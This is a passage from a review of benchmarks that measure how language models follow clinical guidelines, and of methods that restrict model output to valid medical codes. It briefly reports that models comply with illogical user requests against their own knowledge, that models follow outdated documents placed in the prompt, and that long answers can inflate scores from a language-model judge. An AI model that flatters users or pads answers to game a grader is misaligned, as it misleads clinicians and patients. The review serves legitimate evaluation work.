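Scoring adds another problem because the judge looks for one particular action. If the case leaves out the eGFR, asking for it is good medicine, but the tested model scores zero for doing so when the judge is checking whether the next reply recommends nitrofurantoin.

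### Multiple choice from cancer guidelines

*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions, which can be graded without a judge. The questions are based on 55 decision trees, covering 17 cancers, from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres. Each path from the top of a tree to an endpoint became a patient case, with all of that tree's endpoints as the answer options. This produced 16,000 questions, of which automatic quality filters kept 7,747.

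The best of 25 models, GPT-4.1, answered 64.4% of questions correctly. Because some questions have more options than others, Li and colleagues also report a weighted accuracy, in which a question with c options counts for 1 − 1/c, so a two-option question counts for 0.5 and a five-option question for 0.8. GPT-4.1 scored 62.5% on that measure. All five specialised medical models scored below 47% on plain accuracy, possibly because most were built on older general models. With the right decision tree in the prompt, the best score rose to 78%.

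Researchers still use MedGUIDE to score newer methods, but it has weaknesses. Its filter for clinical quality was a model trained on 500 questions that six "medical experts" had rated. According to an appendix, one was a third-year medical student and the others came from biology, stem-cell research, statistical genetics and epidemiology. More seriously, some questions reveal their answers. In the paper's main example, the case describes a plan to give a leukaemia patient six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation, then asks for the next step in consolidation. The correct option is arsenic trioxide consolidation. Another example asks whether to consider whole lung irradiation, and the correct option is to consider it. GPT-4.1 still got that question wrong without the tree, so a hint does not make a question easy, but the score partly reflects attentive reading.

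The review *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* describes models' adherence in oncology studies as generally moderate to high. That is hard to reconcile with the 64% figure, probably because studies use "adherence" to refer to very different tests.

### Eight models and 32,155 recommendations

CPGBench, a benchmark Tan and colleagues published in March 2026, is much broader. Its 32,155 recommendations cover all 24 American medical specialties, and its conversations are in English, German or Chinese. The eight tested models came out between April 2024 and August 2025.

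| Model | Identified the recommendation | Named its guideline | Applied the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

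Even the highest application rate was below the lowest identification rate. Llama 3 8B identified as many recommendations as GPT-5 but applied about a third as many. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models have learned far more guideline content than they apply.

That reading is only partly right, because applying a recommendation is harder than identifying one. A model can identify a recommendation in a conversation that already contains it, even if it has never seen that recommendation before. To apply the recommendation, it has to choose it from everything it could reasonably say next. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if a model used everything it had learned.

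The gap between identifying recommendations and applying them is wider for safety-critical recommendations. Tan and colleagues had a model select 6,632 recommendations where an omission or delay could kill or permanently harm someone within hours to days. All eight models identified a larger share of these than of the full set but applied a smaller share. The share applied fell slightly for GPT-5, from 63.2% to 61.3%, and more for Llama 3 8B, from 21.8% to 16.7%. The selection is rough because the prompt told the model to treat ambiguous recommendations as critical.

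To check the conversations, 56 clinicians licensed in China read 1,500 of them in Chinese translation. In almost every case, they judged it at least partly reasonable to expect the recommendation at that point. They found only 44% of the conversations free of clinical oddities. In most of the rest, the simulated clinician made a minor mistake, such as not mentioning a treatment's risks or not asking enough questions.

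To check the judge, GPT-4o, Tan and colleagues had a separate group of clinicians and postgraduate medical students grade 600 of the tested models' answers. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.84 for identifying recommendations, 0.62 for naming guidelines and 0.70 for applying recommendations. These figures exclude every answer that the human graders marked as a partial match, which was about 44% of the answers for applying recommendations. GPT-4o had to classify each partial match as a success or a failure, and it split them roughly in half. About 40% of the answers in the sample would adhere to the guideline if only full matches counted, and more than 80% would if partial matches counted too.

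The judge passed some answers too generously. For example, when the guideline recommended tebentafusp, the tested model, GPT-4o, said only that newer therapies such as immunotherapy might be an option, and the judge passed the answer because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy. CPGBench is therefore better for ranking models than for estimating how often they give the recommended advice.

### Citations

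Every model scored lowest in the table's naming column. GPT-5 was far ahead of the rest, none of which reached 14%. No model scored above 60% for any country or organisation. Four models, including GPT-4o, never named the right guideline from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility, a small specialist body. Models did better on guidelines from Britain, the United States and the World Health Organization, which presumably appear more often in training text.

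This is a hard test because the title appears nowhere in the conversation, the models had no search tool, and the judge accepted only the guideline the conversation was written from. A model fails if it names another society's guideline, even one that makes the same recommendation. Many doctors would also struggle to name the guideline behind routine advice, but they would usually say so, whereas a language model can make up a plausible title.

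Search tools fix invented titles more easily than they fix mismatches between source and claim. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the cited pages supported the models' statements. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. With GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. An unsupported claim with a real citation may well do more harm than one with a made-up title, because a working link to NICE gives a doctor more reason to trust the answer.

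### With the guideline in the prompt

A model may fail CPGBench because it does not recall the guideline. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, ruled out this cause by putting the full guideline in the prompt. Their benchmark, MEGA-CDP, scores both the decision pathway and the conclusion.

GPT-5.2 turned 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into trees of yes-or-no questions. Each of the 42,353 routes through these trees is a reference pathway with its own invented patient. The test set has 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines. In the single-turn version, the model reads the whole case, writes out its steps and gives a conclusion. In the multi-turn version, the model starts with only the patient's reason for coming and must ask one yes-or-no question at a time until it reaches a conclusion. Its questions count as its pathway.

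The pathway consistency cost compares the model's steps with the reference. A judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, scores each reference step i against each of the model's steps j from 1 to 5, according to whether they make the same decision. The average of five such scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the consistency C(i, j). The distance between the two steps is

D(i, j) = 1 − C(i, j)

An algorithm called dynamic time warping then finds the cheapest way to pair the two lists. It must pair the first steps with each other and the last steps with each other, and it can never move backwards in either list, but it may pair one step with several. If the cheapest route uses K pairs, the cost is their average distance:

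PCC = (1/K) × Σ D(i, j), summed over the K pairs

A cost of 0 means a perfect match. For the cystitis patient, suppose the reference has three steps and the model wrote two, with these consistency scores:

| Reference step | Model's first step: the infection is limited to the bladder and nothing suggests kidney trouble | Model's second step: local resistance to nitrofurantoin is low |
|---|---|---|
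| No signs of a kidney infection | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| eGFR is 45 or more | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Local resistance figures favour nitrofurantoin | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The route with the smallest total distance pairs the first two reference steps with the model's first step and the last reference step with its second. The three distances are 0, 0.5 and 0.2, which sum to 0.7 and average about 0.23. Pairing the eGFR step with the model's second step instead would raise the sum to 1.0.

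The example also shows a weakness in the measure, which counts every step equally even though failing to check the eGFR is the only omission here that could injure the patient. In a pathway of six steps, the median length, leaving out one step entirely and getting the rest right adds a penalty of only about 0.17. Still, when two annotators chose the better pathway overall in each of 200 pairs, the measure matched their choices 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other.

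Chen and colleagues tested 16 models. The table gives seven of them, with costs as percentages, so lower is better.

| Model | Single-turn cost | Single-turn accuracy | Multi-turn cost | Multi-turn accuracy | Dialogues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 23.7 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 45.4 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.6 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 28.7 | 78.2 |
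| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 41.2 | 75.8 | 63.7 | 26.6 | 95.4 |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical) | 42.4 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 35.1 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 37.3 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 22.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 51.3 | 66.2 | 69.2 | 26.3 | 80.0 |

Even when given the guideline and every relevant fact, the most accurate model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reached the wrong conclusion in about a quarter of cases, so forgetting cannot explain its errors. It also followed the reference steps much less closely than GPT-5.4, which followed them most closely of all the models but got 37% of the conclusions wrong.

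In the multi-turn version, accuracy fell by 40.5 percentage points on average and the cost rose by 27. Some of this reflects real difficulty in gathering information. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model here, skipped steps, reversed their order and asked redundant questions in a case where it reached the right answer. But the set-up exaggerates the fall. GPT-5.4 failed to complete a quarter of the dialogues in the required format. The simulated patient, unlike a real one, can answer only "yes" or "no", and it makes up an answer when the case does not contain one, which could send the model down a different branch from the reference. The fixed order is also partly an artefact, since many guidelines list conditions without specifying which to check first.

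Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on medical material did not reliably help. Their clearest comparison is between Baichuan-M3-235B and the general model it was built on, Qwen3-235B-A22B. In the single-turn version, the medical model was nine points less accurate and its pathway was slightly worse. In the multi-turn version, it was more accurate but had a higher cost.

The multi-turn result depends heavily on the measure. Chen and colleagues also calculated the share of reference steps a model covers in the right order, ignoring anything extra it asks. Baichuan-M3-235B had the best multi-turn score of all 16 models on this measure, 52.9% against 36.7% for its parent. It probably asks more questions, which only dynamic time warping penalises. An unnecessary question usually matters much less to a patient than a missed one, so the case against medical fine-tuning is weaker than it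 appears from the main table.

Longer reasoning had a similarly mixed effect. The "thinking" versions of two Qwen models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, had costs 14 to 16 points higher than the ordinary versions in the single-turn version, with the same or slightly better accuracy. Their costs may be higher because they work through some steps in their hidden reasoning and leave them out of the answer. If so, the pathway given to the judge is incomplete, which makes it harder for a doctor to check but does not mean that the model skipped those steps.

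### Real patient records

Invented cases leave out most of what makes a hospital record difficult. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test on real cases. It used the records of 2,400 patients from a research database of a Boston hospital, all with one of four causes of abdominal pain, such as appendicitis. Each model started with the patient's history and had to request examinations and tests before settling on a diagnosis and treatment. The models diagnosed less accurately than physicians, failed to follow diagnostic or treatment guidelines, and misread laboratory results. Changing the order of the same information could also change the diagnosis.

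These were open models from 2023, derived from Llama 2, so their scores are not a guide to how current models perform. The lasting finding is that a model can do well on examination questions but struggle when nobody has selected the relevant facts for it.

Newer models show the same pattern. In November 2026, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues) tested ten systems, including GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi-K3 and two medical products, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence. The benchmark has three levels. The first consists of multiple-choice questions about what a guideline recommends. The second uses short invented cases, each with a clear question. The third uses complete, anonymised laboratory reports from a Chinese hospital, including irrelevant results, without stating the problem. Physicians broke each expected answer into separate points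 and linked every medical claim to a passage in a source document.

On the guideline questions, the systems earned between 97.5% and 99.7% of the available points. On the invented cases they earned between 29% and 66%, and on the laboratory reports between 18% and 45%. Zhao and colleagues split the last level into stages, and the average scores show where the points went:

| Stage, on real laboratory reports | Average share of points |
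|---|---|
| Picking out the relevant findings | 77% |
| Calculating a score or corrected value | 39% |
| Stating the applicable rule and its source | 17% |
| Applying the rule to this patient | 37% |
| Recommending what to do next | 16% |

The 17% partly reflects the scoring. Answers earned those points only if they named a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could therefore apply the right rule and lose the points for not citing it. The 16% for recommendations is more worrying, though a model that relied on an equivalent international guideline may also have lost points. Difficulty alone cannot explain the drop from one level to the next, because the questions, topics and scoring also change. The kinds of dangerous errors the physicians listed, such as altering a reported value or treating an untested value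 as real, were uncommon.

### Improvement over time

In contrast to these low scores, *Rapid improvement in ability of AI to reason using clinical guidelines* (Khattak and Townend, 2026) reports rapid progress. Khattak and Townend wrote 201 scenarios based on 43 NICE guidelines on conditions such as heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease. They asked 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend drugs strictly according to NICE.

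They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's drugs that are right, with recall, the share of the right drugs that the model lists:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If NICE recommends four drugs and the model lists five, three of them correct, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. The best model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 32.1%, compared with 45.7% for the best from 2023, GPT-4 Turbo, and 73.0% for the best from 2024, o1-preview. Accuracy fell for patients with several conditions, and even the top models occasionally suggested dangerous treatments.

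The study appeared as a three-page item in a conference supplement, and its newest models date from 2024. Its best performer was a reasoning model, which is compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings because Khattak and Townend scored only the list of drugs. In MEGA-CDP, too, the reasoning models reached the right conclusion at least as often as the ordinary ones, and scored lower only on the steps they wrote down.

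The trend continues in more recent models. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026), a collaboration between Google and the publisher BMJ, generated 3,200 scenarios from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, and tested seven of Google's smaller Gemini models without giving them any guideline text. The share of answers that agreed with the reference rose from 71.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 83.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Treatment was harder than diagnosis. Major deviations, such as a contraindicated drug or an unsafe dose, made up less than 1% of answers for every model.

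The 63% adherence in CPGBench and the 83% here are not directly comparable, because Bergamaschi and colleagues accept a clinically appropriate alternative, such as an equivalent drug from the same class, whereas CPGBench requires one specific recommendation. Progress can be measured only within a single benchmark, and newer models generally did better on both.

Adherence also varies by location. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of scenarios on topics where American and international advice differ, and told the models which region applied. The models scored an average of 11 points lower on the international versions. Some answers mentioned NHS pathways and the British emergency number but applied American thresholds, an error that a British patient would find hard to detect.

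### Missing information and pressure

Most benchmarks give the model all the information it needs, but patients often leave some out. *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, treats asking for missing context as a separate skill. The models tested at its release did worse at this than at recognising emergencies. MEGA-CDP also suggests that models struggle with this, since their accuracy fell sharply when they had to ask for each fact.

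In the cystitis case, a model that recommends nitrofurantoin without asking about the eGFR will usually be right, because most women with cystitis have adequate kidney function. A benchmark of typical patients would hardly reveal the problem. Detecting it would require pairs of patients with identical symptoms, one with an undisclosed eGFR of 38, and a score for whether the model asked about the eGFR.

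None of the guideline benchmarks is designed to test how models respond to a patient who argues. The closest evidence on user pressure comes from a test with drug names. *When helpfulness backfires* (Shan Chen, Mingye Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave five models illogical requests, such as to write a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen, because of new side effects. The models complied in up to 100% of cases, although they had the knowledge to see the mistake. They refused more often when the prompt explicitly allowed refusal and told them to recall the facts first. A model that writes this note might also agree to ciprofloxacin if a patient insists that nothing else works for her, but the drug-name test does not show that it would.

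Misleading documents can also make a model depart from a guideline. When Bergamaschi and colleagues put an outdated edition of the BMJ text in the prompt, or the edition for the wrong region, every model did worse than with no text. The models had some knowledge of the current advice but followed the document instead. A hospital wants this behaviour when its own rules should override what the model learned in training, but it also means that an old PDF, or an old leaflet pasted in by a patient, can make a good model's answers worse.

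### Judges and the missing doctors

Nearly all of these scores come from a language model acting as judge. On average, these judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Zhao and colleagues compared their judge with three physicians on 1,296 decisions, and it matched the majority in 94.5% of them. Agreement was weakest, for the judge and the physicians alike, on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, which is central to measuring adherence.

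Judges also tend to reward long answers. When Zhao and colleagues told two models to write more, the models' scores rose by about 6 percentage points for every extra 1,000 characters. A longer answer is more likely to mention what the judge is checking for, and most scoring schemes penalise an omission more than an unnecessary test. A model can therefore raise its score by listing every textbook investigation. In a clinic, unnecessary tests cost money and produce false alarms that staff have to deal with.

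A judge's grades are hardest to validate for dangerous answers. Bergamaschi and colleagues' judge gave the same grade as physicians on 89% of 200 answers, but the researchers had tuned its instructions on those same answers. Physicians had rated only one of them a major deviation, so there is very little evidence on whether the judge can recognise major deviations. Google's models also extracted the criteria, wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, which could favour answers written in their own style.

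Outsiders can't easily check the cases either. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Bergamaschi and colleagues release theirs, because publishers restrict the use of the underlying guidelines. Public alternatives include MedGUIDE and a smaller set of patient scenarios in *Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs* (2025), but later models may train on published benchmarks.

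CPGBench, MedGUIDE, MEGA-CDP and Zhao and colleagues' benchmark do not report how doctors would score. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether 63% is worse or better than ordinary practice. Bergamaschi and colleagues did test doctors, and their results suggest that such scores should not be taken at face value. Nine experienced primary care physicians, who divided 200 scenarios among them, agreed with the reference in 50.5% of cases. Agreement was 61% on cases from ordinary clinics and 30% on specialist ones. After the physicians saw a model's advice, their overall agreement rose to 70.0%.

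Only 2% of these doctors' unaided plans contained a major deviation, so the results do not show that they give bad care half the time. The plans mostly lost marks for leaving things out, which may reflect normal practice, since doctors write short notes, spread tests over several visits and refer specialist problems to specialists. The improvement with AI is uncertain, because every doctor got a second look at the case and no group revised its plans without AI. Better plans may not mean healthier patients. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial of an AI assistant in primary care that improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

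Comparisons are fairer on narrower tasks or with equal resources. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) splits one guideline task into finding the risk factors in the text, calculating a risk score and applying the guideline's thresholds, then compares models with clinicians on the result. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), Google researchers gave their system AMIE and 21 primary care physicians the same library of 627 guideline documents, most of them from NICE. Across 100 invented cases, each with several visits, specialists rated AMIE's management plans at least as good overall as the physicians' and better grounded in the guidelines. However, the consultations were text chats with actors, a format that suits a language model much better than a doctor.

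## Restricting output to valid medical codes and terms

Developers can rule out invented codes completely, because checking whether a code exists requires only the official list, not the judgment needed to decide whether a treatment plan follows a guideline. Misassigned codes, such as N10 for the cystitis patient, are much harder to prevent, because the list doesn't show which codes fit a particular patient.

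### Codes written from memory

Both errors occur in entity linking, the task of finding medical phrases in a text and attaching the right terminology code to each. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attach SNOMED CT codes to hospital discharge summaries. All three models have successors, which may do better.

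Each model worked in four settings. In the easiest, the prompt listed the phrases and the model supplied only the codes. In another, the model had to find the phrases itself and give the positions of their first and last characters. Language models count characters badly, so in a third setting the model gave each phrase and which occurrence it was, such as the third "hypertension" in the text. In the retrieval setting, the model listed the phrases, a search program fetched the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names for each phrase, and the model chose among them.

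The table shows how often each model invented codes, meaning codes absent from the then-current US release of March 2025. The first figure is the invented share of all the codes a model wrote, and the second is the invented share of its distinct codes.

| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
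| Model finds phrases and character positions | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Model finds phrases and counts occurrences | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Model chooses from five retrieved concepts | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

The two figures differ because real codes repeat. If a model writes the code for hypertension 80 times and 20 different nonexistent codes once each, invented codes make up 20% of its output but 95% of its distinct codes. Born and colleagues emphasise the higher figures. For a hospital that wants to know how many entries in a record are false, the relevant range is 11% to 19% without retrieval, which is still far too high for unsupervised use.

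Between 3.6% and 4.7% of the distinct codes the models wrote without retrieval had been retired. The training text presumably contained these codes without any sign of their age. The models also mixed editions. SNOMED CT has an international core, to which national bodies and some companies add their own extensions, and each model used codes from between two and ten of these extensions, depending on the setting. With the phrases supplied, Opus combined codes from the NHS with codes from Kaiser Permanente, an American health system. Such codes are real, but a hospital's own edition may not contain them. GPT-5.2 sometimes ignored the instruction to use SNOMED CT and wrote LOINC codes. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, it gave both the correct LOINC code and one for the maximum dimension of a tumour.

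The phrases that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV and WBC. A lack of suitable codes does not explain this, because in every setting without retrieval, at least half of the 100 worst phrases had a valid code in the reference. When the model was given the phrases, all 100 did, but the prompt in that setting required a code for every phrase, with no option to leave one blank.

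Misassigned codes were more common than invented ones. When given the phrases, Opus did best, but it matched the reference on only 45% of them. About 14% of its codes were invented, and the remaining 41% were real codes that differed from the reference. The 41% figure needs caution because Born and colleagues relabelled the summaries with a competing entity-linking system sold by their employer, Emtelligent. They acknowledge that this favours their product. A model that chose a slightly broader concept than Emtelligent's software was marked wrong. The bias does not affect the rate of invented codes, because a code counts as invented only if it is missing from the official release.

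In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), models asked for ICD-10 diagnosis codes returned fabricated codes, incomplete codes and list numbers. They also added comments that broke the data format.

### Format tests and check digits

The simplest safeguard tests only the form of a code. SNOMED CT identifiers and LOINC codes both end in a check digit, which software can calculate from the other digits. LOINC uses the simpler arithmetic. For example, the code 34070-3 marks the contraindications section in the nitrofurantoin label. To check it, the software reads 34070 from right to left, doubles every second digit starting with the first one it reads, and adds together the two digits of any result above nine. This gives 0, 7, 0, 4, 6, which sum to 17. The check digit is the number that brings the sum to the next multiple of ten, in this case 3.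 If a model writes 34080-3, the sum is 18 and the check digit should be 2, so the code fails the check.

Whatever digits come before it, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes the check. A random string of digits therefore has a one-in-ten chance of passing, and passing does not prove that anyone has issued the code.

The format test rejects a larger share of codes invented by models than of random strings, which would fail 90% of the time. In the tables of Born and colleagues, between 96% and 99% of the distinct codes invented without retrieval broke a format rule, nearly always the check digit. (Their conclusion puts the share at about a third, which does not fit the tables.) One possible reason is that the models often garble real codes. SNOMED CT's check digit catches any change to one digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits, so a near copy of a real code is especially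 likely to fail.

A format test of a few lines of software would thus have removed almost all the invented codes in this study, without a copy of the terminology. It would have missed the retired codes, the codes from other editions and all the misassigned codes. Format tests are also much weaker for ICD-10-CM and RxNorm, which have no check digits. For example, the nonexistent ICD-10-CM code N30.07 has the same form as the valid code N30.00.

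### Looking codes up in the current release

A lookup catches an invalid code such as N30.07 because it is not on the list. The program has to use the hospital's own edition of the list and, for a claim, the release in force on the date of care. It also has to check whether a code is active and, for a claim, whether it is complete. SNOMED CT releases keep retired concepts and mark them as inactive, so a program that only checks whether a number appears will accept them. ICD-10-CM contains N30.0 as a heading, but a claim needs one of the complete codes beneath it.

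Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, gives a short proof of what lookup achieves. In Yu's system, a language model and a table of known phrases propose ICD-10 codes for a note. Each code then goes through five checks:

1. The code is in C, the set of all codes in the official codebook.
2. The note contains evidence for it.
3. The note does not negate it.
4. The condition is current, not past or merely expected.
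5. The code does not conflict with ICD-10's rules on which codes exclude each other.

The system outputs a code only if it passes every check. The first check passes only codes in C, the set of valid codes, so every code in the output is in C, however badly the other checks work. This rules out only invented codes, so the output can still include a valid code for an illness the patient doesn't have.

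The checks on the note are meant to reduce misassigned codes. For example, a system that ignores negation might extract the code for pulmonary embolism from "No evidence of pulmonary embolism on CT scan", and the negation check should prevent this. The checks use similarity scores and word patterns, so they can't guarantee that a code is correct. In a test on 5,000 hospital notes, precision was 88% in the results table but 92% in the abstract. By the table's figure, 12% of the output was misassigned.

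The proof is sound, but the measurements deserve little weight. Yu reports that 8% of codes were invented when only the negation check was off, although the lookup was still running and should have blocked them all. For GPT-4 at one setting, the results table lists 90% of codes as correct and 18% as nonexistent. Both figures can't be right, because a nonexistent code cannot be correct and together they total 108%. The system's phrase table also covered only 1,500 of about 78,000 codes.

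A developer must also decide what to do when a code is rejected. Dropping the code leaves the diagnosis out of the data. Asking the model again may produce another guess. Substituting the most similar real code is riskier still, because the invalid code N30.07 is one digit away from both N30.00 and N30.01, and the right choice depends on whether the patient had blood in their urine.

A better repair is to have the model reread the note and choose from a list of codes related to its first answer. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, built a program that does this for each code the model proposes. The list usually has tens of entries, drawn from the ICD-10-CM codes under the same heading, those under neighbouring headings and those that the official index links to the proposed code. If the model first wrote N30.01 for the cystitis patient,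 N30.00 would be on the list, and the words "no blood in the urine" would support choosing it. If it first wrote N10, the headings would not lead to N30.00, which is in a different branch.

Yuan and colleagues designed this step for near misses, such as when a model gives I11.0 (hypertensive heart disease with heart failure) instead of I11.9 (the same disease without heart failure). Sometimes a model wrote the right description next to the wrong code. They report that the step raised F1 by up to 16 points. Searching more widely for related codes finds the right one more often, but it also adds more near misses, which makes the choice harder.

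However, near misses accounted for only a minority of the errors in their own data. On outpatient notes that two experts had coded, the best model with a simple prompt, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 43%. Accepting codes that matched up to two levels higher in the hierarchy raised this to 54%. The remaining errors therefore came from codes in the wrong part of the classification or from diagnoses the model missed.

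### Choosing from retrieved candidates

A system can search the terminology first and give the model a short list to choose from, instead of correcting its code afterwards. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 33 models and the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), a system of about 1,300 categories for family medicine. The test used 437 short Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into a coding search engine. For each one, a program searched a thesaurus of 73,563 expressions for those closest in meaning and gave the model 10 to 200 results. The model had to pick one code, or return an empty answer if none fitted.

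Of the 33 models, 28 reached an F1 score above 80%, and the best, GPT-4.5-preview, reached 87%. Most models invented almost no codes. But always taking the first search result would have scored 80%, so even the best model improved on the search engine by only seven points. Five small models did worse than the first result, and the weakest of them gave its answer in the requested format only 1.5% of the time.

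The SNOMED CT study seems to contradict this. There, too, retrieval nearly eliminated invented codes, but the F1 score was only 19% to 23%. The two tests had little in common beyond the method:

| | ICPC-2 test | SNOMED CT test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the terminology | About 1,300 categories | Several hundred thousand concepts |
| Input | A short expression | A whole discharge summary |
| What the program searched | Everyday terms, abbreviations and official titles | Official full names |
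| Candidates shown | 10 to 200 | 5 |
| Correct answer | Any code the reviewers had accepted | The reference concept |
| Best F1 | 87% | 23% |

All these differences make the SNOMED CT task harder. In a small classification, "cystitis", "bladder infection" and "water infection" can all lead to the same category. SNOMED CT has separate concepts for cystitis, acute cystitis and lower urinary tract infection, and only one of them counts as correct. In the SNOMED CT test, the model also lost marks for every phrase it failed to find. A search for "MCV" among official full names may not return the right concept in the first five results, and then no model can choose it. Born and colleagues do not report how often the right concept was among the five, so we cannot tell how many errors came from the search and how many from the model's choice.

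Many of the wrong choices were probably close to the correct concept. Born and colleagues also calculated an overlap score, which divides the number of characters that the model and the reference both label with a given concept by the number that either labels with it. Opus scored 15% with retrieval. Its score rose to 45% when similar concepts earned partial credit, although this method also gives some credit to loosely related terms.

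In the same study, retrieval raised the models' overlap scores, which depend on the code, from between 5% and 9% to between 12% and 15%. The study also lists F1 scores of 44% to 61% for models that found the phrases and wrote codes from memory. Those scores seem to measure whether the model found the phrase, regardless of the code it attached, so they don't show that retrieval made the coding worse.

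Putting a candidate list in the prompt doesn't prevent the model from writing something else. Both Claude models wrote one invented code even though they were given the candidates, and in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* some models kept producing corrupt entries and made-up diagnoses after the developers added retrieval. The list also reproduces faults in the database it comes from. About 0.6% of the distinct codes in the SNOMED CT retrieval test were retired, presumably because the search index still contained them.

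More elaborate systems imitate the way human coders work. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses several model-driven steps to apply the official coding guidelines to the full ICD-10 system of more than 70,000 codes. It had the best results so far on rare diagnoses, while conventional classifiers trained on hospital data remained better on common ones. It also systematically assigned some codes too rarely, an error that can't be detected by looking up the codes it did assign.

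### Blocking every token outside the list

Constrained decoding turns the list from a suggestion into a rule. At each step of generation, the software blocks every token that would lead outside the permitted set. It keeps the permitted codes in a prefix tree, also called a trie, in which codes with the same beginning share a path. If the only permitted codes are N30.00, N30.01 and N39.0, the tree allows these continuations:

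| Written so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| N3 | 0 or 9 |
| N30.0 | 0 or 1 |
| N39. | 0 |
| N30.00, N30.01 or N39.0 | End of the code |

Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, give the formula for the new probabilities:

p_c(y_t | y_<t) = p(y_t | y_<t) × 1[y_t ∈ A(y_<t)] / Z(y_<t)

In this formula, y_<t is the text so far, y_t is a possible next token and p is the model's own probability for it. A is the set of permitted next tokens. The bracketed term is 1 for a token in that set and 0 for any other. Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

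Suppose the model has written "N3" and gives a probability of 0.3 to "0", 0.2 to "9" and 0.5 to "7". The tree does not permit "7", so Z is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The new probabilities are 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 for "0", 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for "9" and 0 for "7".

The result will be a valid code, but it may be the wrong one. The cystitis patient's code is N30.00. If the software picks tokens at random according to the masked probabilities, it will write N39.0, a urinary tract infection of unspecified site, 40% of the time. If it always picks the most likely token, it will write N30.0 and may then add a 1, for blood that she did not have. Masking also hides the model's uncertainty. The model gave half its probability to "7", the start of N37, a code for disorders of the urethra, and only 30% to "0", but masking raises the figure for "0" to 60%. Software could record Z, the total probability the model gave to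 allowed tokens, and send cases with a low value to a human coder, though Z can also be low because the model was about to write the right code in an unusual format.

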